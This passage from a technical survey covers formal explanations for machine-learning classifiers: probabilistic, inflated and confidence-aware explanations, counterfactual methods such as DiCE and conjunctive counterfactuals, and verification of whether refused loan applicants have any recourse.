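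Proving that no smaller subset qualifies may require checking all of them, or 511 subsets for a nine-feature explanation. Bassan and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that finding a subset-minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard even for decision trees, where the exact version takes polynomial time. For models written as general logical circuits, finding the smallest probabilistic explanation is NP^PP-hard. NP^PP is a class of problems in which a program must search through many candidates and count inputs to check each one. Counting is needed here because a single counterexample does not rule out a probabilistic explanation.

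A locally minimal explanation is much easier to find. In a decision tree, a program can count the inputs that follow each path and add up the counts for paths that end in the right class, so each test is quick. Izza and colleagues' method is also fast for naive Bayes models if the model's scores are rounded to a few decimal places. In their experiments on trees and decision diagrams, at least 94.6% of the explanations were subset-minimal, so in practice a locally minimal explanation rarely includes features that could be removed.

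### How much shorter the explanations become

For random forests and neural networks, exact counting is usually out of reach. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva estimate the probability in two ways. The simpler one draws N random inputs that match the instance on S and runs the model on each. The estimate is within ε of the true probability, except with a chance of at most η, if

N ≥ ln(2/η) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most five percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, this takes 738 samples. Reducing the error to one point takes about 18,400. The deletion algorithm makes many such tests, so it has to divide the permitted chance of failure among them. This guarantees, with confidence 1 − η, that the explanation's true probability is at least δ − ε.

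The other way uses a program that approximately counts the solutions of a logical formula. Its error is a percentage of the true count. This gives a stronger guarantee than sampling, but counting is slower. They used sampling for the forests and counting for binarized networks, which are small neural networks whose weights and internal signals are only −1 or 1.

The table combines results from both papers, with the average number of features in each explanation:

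| Model | Dataset | Exact | Probabilistic | δ | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | spam emails | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.95 | 0.01 s |
| Decision tree | printed letters | 8.2 | 8.0 | 0.95 | under 0.01 s |
| Naive Bayes | mushrooms (*agaricus*) | 10.3 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 1.3 s |
| Random forest | German credit | 12.3 | 3.2 | 0.95 | 5.4 s |
| Random forest | radar signals | 21.5 | 2.9 | 0.95 | 6.6 s |
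| Random forest | *parity5+5* | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.95 | 0.4 s |
| Binarized network | digits, 0 or 8 | 28.8 | 10.1 | 0.99 | 345 s |

In the radar example, three features preserved the class for about 96% of inputs, so the other 18 or so were needed only to rule out exceptions among the remaining 4%. By contrast, the class in *parity5+5*, an artificial dataset, depends on whether a count is odd or even. Any unknown feature in that count can reverse the class, so allowing exceptions hardly shortens the explanations.

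For the network, an exact explanation took about half a second to compute, while the probabilistic one took nearly six minutes, and 11 of 100 attempts timed out. The counting is the slow part, so a shorter explanation can be much harder to compute than a longer one.

Whether the exceptions are acceptable depends on the reader. An engineer who wants to know what drives a forest's predictions will probably prefer an explanation with three features to one with 21. A refused applicant may be similar to one of the exceptions, and needs to know that exceptions exist.

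### Averaging over all decisions

Bassan and colleagues found that the difficulty disappears if one explains the model's decisions in general instead of a single decision. Their averaged, or *global*, explanation is a set of features S with

E over x [ Pr over z (κ(z) = κ(x) | zᵢ = xᵢ for every i ∈ S) ] ≥ δ.

The left-hand side is the chance that a random person x and a person z, drawn at random from those with the same values on S as x, get the same decision.

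In the loan model, half the applicants have a guarantor and all of them are approved, so any two of them get the same decision. Three in four of the rest are refused, so two of them chosen at random get the same decision with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 5/8. The average for S = {guarantor} is therefore 13/16, or 81%. Adding the job to S raises the average to 7/8, or 88%, because people with neither a guarantor nor a job always agree, and people with a job but no guarantor agree half the time. Yet the same step lowers the refused applicant's own probability from 75% to 50%.

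Adding a feature never lowers this average. If a share p of a group is refused, two randomly chosen members receive the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another feature splits the group into subgroups, and p is the weighted average of their shares. Because the curve p² + (1 − p)² bends upwards, its average over the subgroups is at least its value at p. Some people's probabilities may fall, but others rise by at least as much in total. Bassan and colleagues proved the result for any distribution of inputs, even when features depend on each other.

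The deletion algorithm therefore works again and returns a subset-minimal explanation. How quickly it runs depends on the distribution:

- For a decision tree, it takes polynomial time if the average itself can be computed in polynomial time, as it can when the features are independent. The single-decision version is NP-hard even when all inputs are equally likely.
- For any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks and tree ensembles, it takes polynomial time when the distribution is *empirical*. This means that the probabilities are frequencies in a fixed dataset. For networks and ensembles, the single-decision version stays NP-hard.

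For networks and ensembles, a greedy method can also find an averaged explanation whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest, given a fixed dataset and independent features. For single decisions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset has only one record.

The empirical condition has a weakness. Suppose every applicant in the dataset has a different income. Fixing income then leaves only one matching record, which agrees with itself, so {income} scores 100% whatever the model does. Grouping incomes into bands before the calculation reduces the problem.

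An averaged explanation can show an auditor that the guarantor largely determines the bank's decisions, but it doesn't show why the bank refused a particular applicant.

### Excluding inputs that cannot occur

A constraint shortens an explanation while keeping it true for every input the constraint allows. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that decides which students to interview based on which of the courses L, K, P and A they took. One student who took P and A but not L or K gets an interview. Without constraints, the only sufficient explanation is that the student took P and A and did not take L.

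However, the university requires every student to take P or L, and it requires P for A and either A or L for K. Anyone who took A must also have taken P, so P adds nothing to the explanation and can be dropped. The paper proves that, for the decisions it considers, every explanation computed without the constraints contains one that is valid with them, so adding true constraints never requires lengthening an existing explanation.

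A false constraint excludes inputs that can occur, so it is as dangerous as an incomplete sample. For example, if the university lets a transfer student take A without P or L, the classifier might reject that student, even though "took A but not L" is provably sufficient under the rules.

Some constraints are safer than others. A person can't have two dates of birth, so ruling out such inputs excludes no real case. A prerequisite holds until someone waives it. Patterns in past data, such as the absence of applicants under 21 with a mortgage, are the least safe. Anyone who relies on the explanation should check each new case against the constraints. The guarantee doesn't cover a case that breaks one, and a program can detect such cases without proving anything about the classifier.

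The instance needs the same check. If it breaks a constraint, the solver may find no counterexample simply because no permitted input matches the fixed values. The test would then accept those values without showing that they determine the classifier's decision. These constraints describe which inputs can exist, not what a particular person can change.

### Giving ranges instead of exact values

An explanation that gives a range, such as "aged 25 or under" in the reoffending tree, covers more people than one that gives an exact value. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) start from a sufficient explanation and widen each value into the largest range or set of values that still guarantees the class.

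Their example is a model that grades students from a quiz Q, an exam X, homework H and an optional project R, each marked out of 10. The final score is

max(0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H, R),

and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with Q = 5, X = 10, H = 5 and R = 8 scores 8 and gets a B. One sufficient explanation is {Q = 5, R = 8}. The project alone secures at least a B, and with Q = 5 even full marks on the exam and homework give only 8.5, which is short of an A.

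The algorithm now raises Q in steps of 0.2, assuming full marks on the exam and homework. At 6.6 the score is 8.98, still a B, but at 6.8 it would be 9.04, an A. Q can also fall to 0, because the project score is enough to keep the grade at a B. For R, the same procedure gives a range from 7 to 8.8. The inflated explanation is therefore "Q is at most 6.6 and R is between 7 and 8.8". It uses the same two features as before with the same certainty, but it covers many more students.

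For features without an order, the algorithm tries adding one value at a time. In another example, a model rates a young driver with a red car as an accident risk. The inflated explanation is that the driver is young or senior and the car is red, blue, green or black, so the reader can see that red has no special role.

The order of widening can affect the result. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least £60,000, and an applicant has £40,000 and £30,000. Widening income first gives "income at least £30,000 and savings at least £30,000". Widening savings first gives "income at least £40,000 and savings at least £20,000". Both explanations are valid and neither can be widened further, so the lender has to choose which feature to widen first.

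Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests of 100 trees for 38 datasets. A forest compares each number with a limited set of thresholds, so the algorithm can treat all values between two adjacent thresholds as one value and needs no arbitrary step size. The algorithm widened at least some explanations on all but three datasets. A necessary feature with only two possible values cannot be widened, since allowing both would make the feature unnecessary.

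On the German credit data, an ordinary explanation took 0.36 seconds on average and an inflated one took 4.2 seconds. The slowest dataset averaged 144 seconds, but most took only a few. Inflated explanations are somewhat longer and don't use fewer features. Because ranges keep the full guarantee, they are a safer first improvement to an individual's explanation than a probability threshold.

### Preserving the model's confidence

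Shortening an explanation can hide how close some of the cases it covers are to a different decision. Chagas and colleagues give the example of two flowers with the same petal length and width, both classified as *Iris setosa*. The petal measurements are sufficient for that class, so the same explanation covers both flowers, but the model assigns the first a 2% chance of being another species and the second a 49% chance.

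Confidence-aware explanations, described earlier for boosted trees, require every input in the covered region to score beyond a chosen threshold. This is stricter than ordinary sufficiency, whereas a probabilistic explanation is looser. The confidence requirement is still monotone, because fixing another feature only removes inputs from the region.

In the experiments, the strictest threshold was 75% of the instance's own score, before the conversion to a probability. The table gives the averages for one of the two classes in each dataset:

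| Dataset | Confidence in the instance | Guaranteed by ordinary explanation | Features | Guaranteed with threshold | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 84% | 59% | 3.5 | 81% | 5.3 |
| Adult | 87% | 58% | 4.9 | 84% | 6.7 |
| Mushroom | 99% | 62% | 3.3 | 99% | 8.0 |
| Spambase | 92% | 52% | 13.3 | 89% | 19.1 |

Ordinary explanations for spam decisions guaranteed only 52% confidence on average, just above the 50% at which the class changes. The new explanations are 38% to 50% longer than the ordinary ones on three of the datasets and more than twice as long on Mushroom. Chagas and colleagues call the extra length modest because they compare it with the total number of features, and for Spambase it is about 10% of the 57 features.

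A better guarantee doesn't always require a longer explanation. A search for any explanation with a better guarantee found one of the same length for between 1% and 34% of instances, depending on the dataset and class. The search had to recompute the explanation from scratch instead of adding to the old one, because the better explanation may not use all the same features.

The confidence in these guarantees is the model's own score. A model can be 89% confident and still be wrong far more than 11% of the time. The threshold therefore describes the model's confidence in its decision across the covered cases, and checking whether that confidence is accurate requires a separate test against real outcomes.

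## Computing a change that is certain to alter the decision

Most methods that advise people look for a counterfactual point, a nearby input that the classifier puts in the desired class, because a contrastive explanation doesn't give new values to aim for.

### Searching for a nearby point

Wachter and colleagues treat the search as a minimisation problem. For an original input x, a model that gives each input a score f, and a target score y′, they solve

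min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is large when the score for the new input x′ is far from the target, and the second is the distance between x′ and the original input. The program starts from a random x′, improves it in small steps, and raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. It repeats this from several starting points and keeps the best result, because a single search can end at a poor solution.

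The advice depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. To bring one student's prediction up to average, the search with plain squared distance raised the earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, although such averages normally stop at about 4. They then divided each feature's change by a measure of how much the feature typically varies, and added up the results. With this distance, the search changed only the exam score, from 18.3 to 34.9. For two black students, the suggested changes also included being white. The students can't act on that suggestion, but it is evidence that the model uses race.

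*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) presents Growing Spheres, a method that needs only the classifier's outputs. It samples points around the original in successively wider layers until one gets a different class. It then resets that point's features to their original values, starting with the smallest change, as long as the point stays in the new class.

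*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE, which returns several points so that a person can choose among them. Its objective favours points that get the desired class, are close to the original and differ from each other. For two points at distance D, the diversity term is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. DiCE stops rewarding a higher score once a point is safely past the decision threshold, because aiming for a score of 1 would require larger changes than necessary.

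None of these searches guarantees the closest point. Khouna and Emine warn in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) that heuristic searches can recommend a much larger change than needed, and may do so for some people and not others. For tree ensembles, solvers can find a provably closest point. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) gives a fast way to do this. An ensemble divides the inputs into boxes, each with a single class. Once a program has indexed these boxes, it only has to look up the nearest one with a different class and find the closest point in it.

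### What a single point leaves out

Even a provably closest point is subject to the condition in Wachter and colleagues' definition that "all other variables had remained constant". The refused loan applicant has a steady job but no savings and no guarantor. The advice to gain savings fails if they lose the job, but still works if they find a guarantor. The closest point alone doesn't show which of these changes would make the advice fail.

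*On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (Virgolin and Fracaros, 2022) treats the features to change separately from the features to keep. If someone aims for the closest point that gets a different decision and falls short on a feature they were supposed to change, the advice always fails, since otherwise a closer point would have worked. But they can still reach the point by continuing in the same direction. A change in a feature that was supposed to stay the same can be worse, because the person may be unable to reverse it. For example, inflation might rise so much that the bank stops making the type of loan they applied for.

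Virgolin and Fracaros's search favours points that keep the desired class when the kept features change randomly, which it tests with 64 samples per point. For random forests, an ordinary search found roughly the same point in 63% of cases on housing data but only 8% on reoffending data. They acknowledge that keeping the class in every sample does not prove that a point will always keep it, because a model can behave differently at inputs between the samples.

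### Listing every closest alternative

The philosophers Stalnaker and Lewis give a stricter account of counterfactual statements, in which "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in all the closest possible worlds where A is true. Ignatiev and colleagues apply this to classifiers by measuring distance as the number of features that differ from the original input. Their *closest-world* explanation lists every input that gets a different class with the fewest features changed.

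The refused applicant has two such inputs, one with savings added and one with a guarantor, so the explanation is "savings or a guarantor". It still assumes that everything else stays the same, so it doesn't cover the applicant losing their job. The list of closest inputs can also be infinite, for example if savings is an amount of money and any amount above £10,000 would secure the loan.

### Adding the features to keep

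The alternative that Ignatiev and colleagues propose is a *conjunctive counterfactual explanation*. It has three parts:

- a set B of features to change
- a *witness* w, an input that gives the new values for B and matches the original everywhere else
- a set K of features to keep

With v as the original input and q as the new class, the guarantee is

∀x ∈ X: (xᵢ = wᵢ for every i ∈ B) ∧ (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ K) → κ(x) = q.

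Everyone who makes the changes in B and keeps the features in K gets class q, whatever their other features are. B must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it could change the decision. A useful explanation needs a small K, because putting every unchanged feature in K would always work but the guarantee would then cover only the witness.

The construction uses methods from earlier sections:

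1. Find a contrastive explanation B, and save the input with a different class that the solver found. This is the witness.
2. Compute a sufficient explanation A for the witness's new class.
3. Let K be the features in A that are not in B.

This works because A always contains B. Suppose a sufficient set for the witness left out a feature in B. Copying only the witness's values on that set to the original applicant would produce an input that gets the new class but differs from the original in only some of the features in B. This contradicts the minimality of B. The deletion algorithm in step 2 therefore only needs to test the features outside B.

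In the loan case, the contrastive explanations are {savings} and {guarantor}, and each gives a witness to explain:

| Witness | Feature taken out | Refused applicant with the remaining values | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| steady job, savings, no guarantor | steady job | no job, savings, no guarantor | keep |
| | guarantor | none exists | free to vary |
| steady job, no savings, guarantor | steady job | none exists | free to vary |
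| | savings | none exists | free to vary |

The first explanation is "gain savings and keep the job", which is certain to work whether or not the applicant has a guarantor. The applicant who resigned in order to cash in a workplace pension would have learned from it that keeping the job mattered too. The second is "find a guarantor", which is certain to work by itself.

Because the order of the tests can affect K, a lender should start with the features that people find hardest to keep steady.

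The guarantee is narrower for the features that change, because it covers only the witness's exact values and not even a slightly higher income. This matters less for tree ensembles, because their output changes only when a value crosses a threshold. For other models, the method for inflated explanations could widen the values into ranges. The basic method also minimises the set of features to change, not the size of each change, so the witness may include a larger raise than necessary. Ignatiev and colleagues note that an extra solver call can reduce the raise.

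### How well it works in practice

Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, which had between 7 and 60 features. They used boosted trees with a MaxSAT solver and small ReLU networks with a mixed-integer solver. The networks had only 24 hidden units each. Every conjunctive explanation finished within the five-minute limit:

| Average per explanation | Boosted trees | ReLU networks |
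|---|---|---|
| Features to change | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Features to keep | 8.2 | 20.6 |
| Share of features free to vary | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| Time | 2.1 s | 0.31 s |

The median number of features to change was one for both types of model.

The closest-world method was tested only on the trees, because it can't list the infinitely many alternatives that a network with continuous features may have. It timed out on 428 predictions, about 11%. On the others, it listed a median of 19 alternatives and a maximum of 17,697. Its average time was at least 51.9 seconds, counting each unfinished run as 300 seconds.

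The figure of 58.3% for trees is somewhat inflated because it includes features that the models never use. On *promoters*, a dataset of DNA sequences, the trees use one of the 58 features, and that feature has to change. Of the features that the models use, 48.9% are free.

The results for networks are much weaker. Someone who has to change two features and hold 20 others at exact values has little room for other changes. In 21.8% of cases, the explanation covered only the witness, so it guaranteed no more than an ordinary counterfactual point. One cause is that the solver often returned a witness barely past the decision boundary. Choosing a witness with the largest possible margin reduced the share of such cases to 11.8% and took about 4 milliseconds longer, but a larger margin may require a larger change from the person.

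Ignatiev and colleagues also compared their method with the three point methods on the same predictions. The last column gives the share of cases in which the conjunctive explanation changed no more features than the point did:

| Model | Point method | Valid points found | Features changed by the point | Time per point | Conjunctive changes no more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | DiCE | 3,754 | 2.3 | 0.48 s | 87% |
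| | Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.5 | 5.5 s | 95% |
| | Wachter | 3,461 | 20.6 | 41.1 s | 100% |
| ReLU networks | DiCE | 3,755 | 2.1 | 0.41 s | 80% |
| | Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.8 | 27.6 s | 97% |
| | Wachter | 3,357 | 20.1 | 4.2 s | 99.7% |

The stronger guarantee therefore doesn't usually require changing more features. DiCE is the only close competitor, and it was about four times as fast on the trees. DiCE sometimes changes fewer features, because a subset-minimal set is not always the smallest. For the networks trained on *promoters*, it changed an average of 4.2 features, compared with 6.1 for the conjunctive explanations.

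The comparison is less fair for the other two methods. Wachter's method minimises the total size of the changes, not their number, and the version tested aimed for a probability of 1, a kind of target that DiCE avoids. Growing Spheres benefited from a setup that treated every feature as a number. On data that included categories, Virgolin and Fracaros found that Growing Spheres succeeded for only 46% of credit decisions and 30% of reoffending decisions by random forests, while DiCE always succeeded.

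One can also compute a sufficient explanation for a DiCE point. On the trees, this left about as many features free as the conjunctive method did. In 22.6% of cases, however, the explanation left out at least one of DiCE's suggested changes. Ignatiev and colleagues regard this as a practical limitation, but it is also useful, because the person can skip the omitted changes and still get the new class if the remaining values are sufficient for it.

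### Which properties conflict

An ideal method would always find an answer (Success), mention only new facts (Novelty) and guarantee a different decision for everyone to whom those facts apply (Strong Validity). Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that no method can do all three for every classifier.

A simpler loan rule shows why. Suppose a bank approves only people who have both a steady job and savings, and an applicant has a job but no savings. The only new facts available are gaining savings and losing the job. Savings alone don't guarantee approval, because the bank refuses people with savings and no job, and losing the job doesn't help either. A method must therefore do one of three things:

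- give no answer
- mention the job, which the applicant already has
- say only "savings" and rely on the job staying the same

Conjunctive explanations use the second option. This seems best for an applicant, because being told to keep a job is a minor inconvenience and the other options leave out something they need to know.

Amgoud and Cooper define nine properties and identify seven sets of these properties that can't all hold together. Two of the sets conflict obviously, because they require an explanation to use only the person's current facts and also to contain something new. The other conflicts are more informative. For example, a method can't always give a non-empty explanation that consists only of new facts and is the same for everyone who got the same decision.

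From these properties, they derive five types of counterfactual. A *necessary* reason consists of current facts whose absence would change the decision. A *sufficient* reason here consists of facts whose presence would change it, so it is sufficient for avoiding the current class. The examples use the original loan rule, which also approves anyone with a guarantor:

| Type | What it guarantees | Example for the refused applicant |
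|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Anyone without these facts gets a different decision | no guarantor |
| Sceptical necessary | This person gets a different decision if exactly these facts change, whatever the new values are | no savings |
| Global sufficient | Anyone with these facts gets a different decision | steady job and savings |
| Sceptical sufficient | The same, using only facts new to this person | guarantor |
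| Credulous sufficient | This person gets a different decision if they gain these facts and nothing else changes | savings |

Amgoud and Cooper show that distance-based methods all give credulous reasons, whatever distance they use. A better distance measure can therefore make the advice easier to follow, but it can't ensure that the advice still holds when other features change. They also prove that every credulous reason is the part of some global sufficient reason that isn't already true of the instance. For an applicant who already has a steady job, for example, "savings" is the new part of "steady job and savings". A conjunctive explanation also includes the steady job and labels it as something to keep.

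They suggest that necessary reasons suit people best, because one short statement covers every possible new value. But these reasons don't always exist. In their example, a program sends a friend who likes reading to the cinema on a freezing day, and no set of facts in this case is certain to alter the decision however those facts change. Even when a necessary reason exists, a person still has to find a new value they can reach.

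### Certain to work, but perhaps impossible to do

A conjunctive explanation guarantees what the model will do, provided that the lender hasn't replaced the model by the time the person applies again. It doesn't show whether the person can make the change. In the version of the loan rule with "aged 50 or over" in place of "guarantor", one explanation for the 32-year-old applicant can be that being 50 is certain to secure approval. Following the other explanation, "gain savings and keep the job", may depend on an employer's decisions. Restricting the search to features the person can change would rule out such advice, but Amgoud and Cooper point out that this may leave no counterfactual to find.

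## Stating what a person can change and proving when no change will help

To keep its advice within a person's reach, a program needs an exact description of the changes that person can make. When a search finds no change that would help, this description also lets the program determine whether the model will always refuse the person or the search missed an option.

### Writing an action set

An *action* is a list of amounts, one per feature, to add to a person's current values. If the current values are v and the action is a, the new input is v + a. The *action set*, Act(v), contains every action open to that person, including doing nothing. In practice it is a list of constraints that a solver can read. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) give most of these examples in *Prediction without Preclusion*:

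| Kind of feature | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable | The number of dependants stays the same | change = 0 |
| One-directional | "Has applied before" can go from no to yes but not back | change ≥ 0 |
| Whole-number | A person has between 0 and 10 accounts | new value is 0, 1, 2, … or 10 |
| Category-encoded | The features "married" and "single" together record marital status | new married + new single = 1 |
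| Banded | An income of at least 5K is also at least 3K | new "5K or more" ≤ new "3K or more" |
| Linked by logic | Someone without a job works no hours | 0 ≤ new weekly hours ≤ 168 × new employed |
| Linked by cause | Staying longer at an address also makes a person older | change in years at address ≤ change in age |

Yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so the hours constraint forces the hours to 0 when "employed" is 0.

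People can't choose to change their age, but it increases while they wait. A program that holds age fixed would therefore rule out every action that takes time. If the program instead lets a person's years at an address increase without increasing their age to match, it would recommend changes that nobody can make.

### The cheapest permitted action

Ustun and colleagues define the best advice as the solution to an optimisation problem, where q is the desired class:

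minimise cost(a) over a ∈ Act(v), subject to κ(v + a) = q.

For a linear classifier, an integer program can represent the search for an action that would change the decision. A mixed-integer solver then either finds the lowest-cost action or proves that none exists. The program restricts continuous features such as income to a grid of values, but a fine enough grid doesn't affect whether such an action exists or its cost.

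Suppose a linear model approves anyone with at least 10 points, and an applicant has 6. Each extra year at the same address adds 2 points, each year of age subtracts 3, and a guarantor adds 5. Each year of waiting therefore loses the applicant a point, but a program that ignores the link between time at an address and age may recommend staying there for two years. The only useful action is to find a guarantor. If the applicant can't find one, no permitted action adds any points, so the applicant can't change the refusal.

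### When a sufficient set proves that nothing will help

Let F be the features a person cannot change, and suppose the person can set the others to any combination of values. The inputs they can reach are then those that agree with v on F. The refusal is fixed exactly when the model refuses all of these inputs, which is the definition of F being a sufficient set for the refusal. The same holds for any other prediction.

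Any method that tests sufficiency can therefore also test for recourse. If F is sufficient, the deletion algorithm can shrink it to a short explanation containing only things the person cannot change. By the duality theorem, F is sufficient exactly when every contrastive explanation includes something the person cannot change.

For example, the 32-year-old refused under the loan rule with an age condition can still reverse the refusal by building up savings. If they cannot save either, they can act on neither contrastive explanation, {savings} or {age}, and {no savings, under 50} proves that no change they can make will reverse the refusal.

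Most real action sets don't let the changeable features vary freely. The check then has to run over the *reachable set*,

Reach(v) = {v + a : a ∈ Act(v)},

and the refusal is fixed if the model refuses every input in it. This can happen even when no feature is immutable.

### How the most accurate model can leave people without recourse

Kothari and colleagues illustrate this with 150 past borrowers and two yes-or-no features: whether the person has applied before and whether they are 60 or over. Both can change from no to yes but not back.

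| Applied before | 60 or over | Did not repay | Repaid | Most accurate decision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 25 | approve | 10 |
| no | yes | 11 | 25 | approve | 11 |
| yes | no | 12 | 25 | approve | 12 |
| yes | yes | 27 | 15 | refuse | 15 |

A person with "no" for both features can eventually reach all four rows. A person in the last row must stay there, because neither feature can go back to "no". The model refuses all 42 people in that row, including 15 who repaid their loans, and nothing they do can change its decision.

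Training worked correctly. Approving the last group as well would raise errors from 48 to 60, so a method that optimizes only accuracy will always produce a classifier that refuses them.

### Listing every reachable input

Kothari and colleagues call the task of checking for such cases *recourse verification*. A verification method can give three answers:

- **Yes**, with a permitted action that gets the desired decision.
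- **No**, with a proof that every permitted action fails.
- **No conclusion**, if it has neither.

One method uses a solver to find the smallest action that satisfies the constraints, adds the resulting input to a list, forbids that action and repeats. Once the solver proves that no actions are left, the method runs the classifier on every input in the list. The person has recourse if the classifier approves at least one of them, and has none otherwise. If the user stops the listing early, an approval still proves that recourse exists, but refusals don't prove that it doesn't.

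The list of reachable combinations can grow exponentially with the number of features, so the method first splits the features into groups that no constraint connects. If three groups have 4, 5 and 6 reachable combinations, the method only has to find those 15 and can assemble all 120 full combinations from them. The list doesn't depend on the classifier, so the same list works for any number of models of any type. However, every feature must have a limited number of values, so Kothari and colleagues had to divide continuous features such as income into bands.

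### Inferring recourse from the error rate

Sometimes a model's error rate is enough to establish that a person has recourse. A model's *false-negative rate* is the share of deserving people, such as borrowers who repaid, whom it refuses. Take a dataset with n⁺ deserving people, of whom r have features that the person in question could reach. Kothari and colleagues prove that the model must offer this person recourse if

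false-negative rate < r / n⁺.

Suppose the model offers no recourse. Then it refuses every reachable input, so it refuses all r of those deserving people. Its false-negative rate is therefore at least r / n⁺, which contradicts the condition.

In the example, 90 people repaid, and 15 of them are in the last row, so the theorem guarantees recourse for that row under any model with a false-negative rate below 15/90. The most accurate model's rate is exactly 15/90, so the theorem does not apply to it. For a person with "no" for both features, r is 90, so every model that approves at least one of the 90 borrowers who repaid gives that person recourse.

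The theorem can only prove that recourse exists. It is also of little use when few people in the dataset are in the reachable set, which is common when there are many features.

### How often it happens in credit data

Kothari and colleagues then trained three types of model on each of three credit datasets: *heloc*, on home-equity credit lines (5,842 people), *german* (1,000) and *givemecredit* (120,268). They compared the reachable sets with two earlier methods, DiCE and the integer program of Ustun and colleagues. They call advice that breaks a constraint a *loophole*, and a failure to find any advice when some exists a *blindspot*. The figures are shares of the people each model refused:

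| Dataset | Model | Fixed predictions | DiCE loopholes | DiCE blindspots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | logistic regression | 22.2% | 34.4% | 21.0% |
| | boosted trees | 22.3% | 42.1% | 21.1% |
| | random forest | 31.3% | 29.5% | 19.8% |
| german | logistic regression | 7.4% | 16.6% | 0.9% |
| | boosted trees | 7.1% | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| | random forest | 28.6% | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| givemecredit | logistic regression | 15.6% | 34.6% | 4.7% |
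| | boosted trees | 16.5% | 34.7% | 5.0% |
| | random forest | 0.2% | 57.7% | 2.3% |

Loopholes are the more harmful failure, because the person receives advice that looks normal and may spend months following it. Blindspots are visible but hard to interpret. For the boosted trees on *heloc*, DiCE found nothing for 42.7% of the people refused. About half had no recourse, and DiCE missed the recourse available to the rest.

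The integer program works only for linear models, here logistic regression. It had almost no blindspots, but its loophole rates were 41.1% on *heloc*, 2.2% on *german* and 40.7% on *givemecredit*. The version tested could enforce limits on single features but not links between features. On *heloc* it gave advice to 85.9% of refused people, although only 77.8% had any recourse, so about 8% received advice when no change they could make would have helped.

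With fewer constraints, the picture looked much better than it was. When Kothari and colleagues kept only the immutability and whole-number constraints for *heloc*, the integer program found an action for 99.9% of the people whom logistic regression refused. For 95.5%, that action broke one of the constraints left out. Adding the one-directional limits reduced the 99.9% to 85.9%, and the links between features brought it down to the true 77.8%. (The paper's main text gives the first figure as about 99% and attributes it to a set that includes one-directional limits, which its detailed results do not support.)

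Equally accurate models can differ in how many people they leave without recourse. On *heloc*, the boosted trees and the random forest ranked applicants almost equally well, but the forest's share of fixed predictions was nine percentage points higher. A lender could therefore choose the boosted trees and lose almost no ranking accuracy. The lender should compare numbers of people as well as percentages, because each model rejects a different group of applicants.

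### Training a model to offer recourse

A lender can also make recourse a goal of training. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for boosted trees. The lender sets a target rate, such as recourse for 70% of refused applicants, and a limit on the effort involved. After adding each tree, the program measures the share of refused people in the training data for whom it can prove that a change within that limit would work, and adjusts the weight given to recourse in the next tree.

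To find such a proof, the program goes through the trees in order, narrowing a box of inputs. In each tree, it picks a branch that the person can still reach, cuts the box down to that branch and adds the branch's lowest possible score to a total. The box always contains at least one input that the person can reach, and if the final total is positive, every such input gets an approval. If the total is not positive, a different choice of branches might have worked, so the failure doesn't show that the person has no recourse.

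At equal accuracy, 99% of people in the FICO credit data and 77% in the bail data had recourse under the method, compared with 90% and 64% under the best earlier method. These figures count only changes within the effort limit, so the remaining 1% and 23% may include people who have recourse that takes more effort.

### Checking everyone who might apply

An audit of past applicants can miss fixed predictions among future ones. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents ReVer, which checks a whole region of possible people at once. A region is *confined* if everyone in it has a fixed prediction and *responsive* if everyone in it has recourse, though many regions are neither.

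ReVer works with linear classifiers and looks for confined boxes. A box is a region with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. It is confined if no person and action satisfy all three of these requirements, which can be written as linear inequalities: the person is in the box, the action is permitted and the new score is high enough.

The proof uses Farkas' lemma. Under this theorem, a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when you can multiply them by non-negative numbers and add them up to get a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. For example, x ≤ 2 and −x ≤ −3 add up to 0 ≤ −1, so no number is both at most 2 and at least 3. ReVer's solver searches for a box and these multipliers together, and favours large boxes.

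Farkas' lemma allows fractional solutions, but some features, such as the number of guarantors, must be whole numbers. Lawless and colleagues prove that for many common constraints, including features that can change in only one direction and simple links between features, a fractional solution exists only if a whole-number one does. For other constraints, ReVer has to fix some of the whole-number features and find a separate proof for each combination of their values.

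The people in each dataset were grouped by their immutable characteristics, which gave 155 groups for *heloc*. An audit that checked only the training data found recourse for everyone it looked at in 91.6% of these groups, but everyone actually had recourse in only 54.2%. Checking 100 random points in each group still gave 66.5%. ReVer took under five seconds on average. None of the *heloc* groups was entirely confined, compared with 18.3% of the 715 groups in *givemecredit*.

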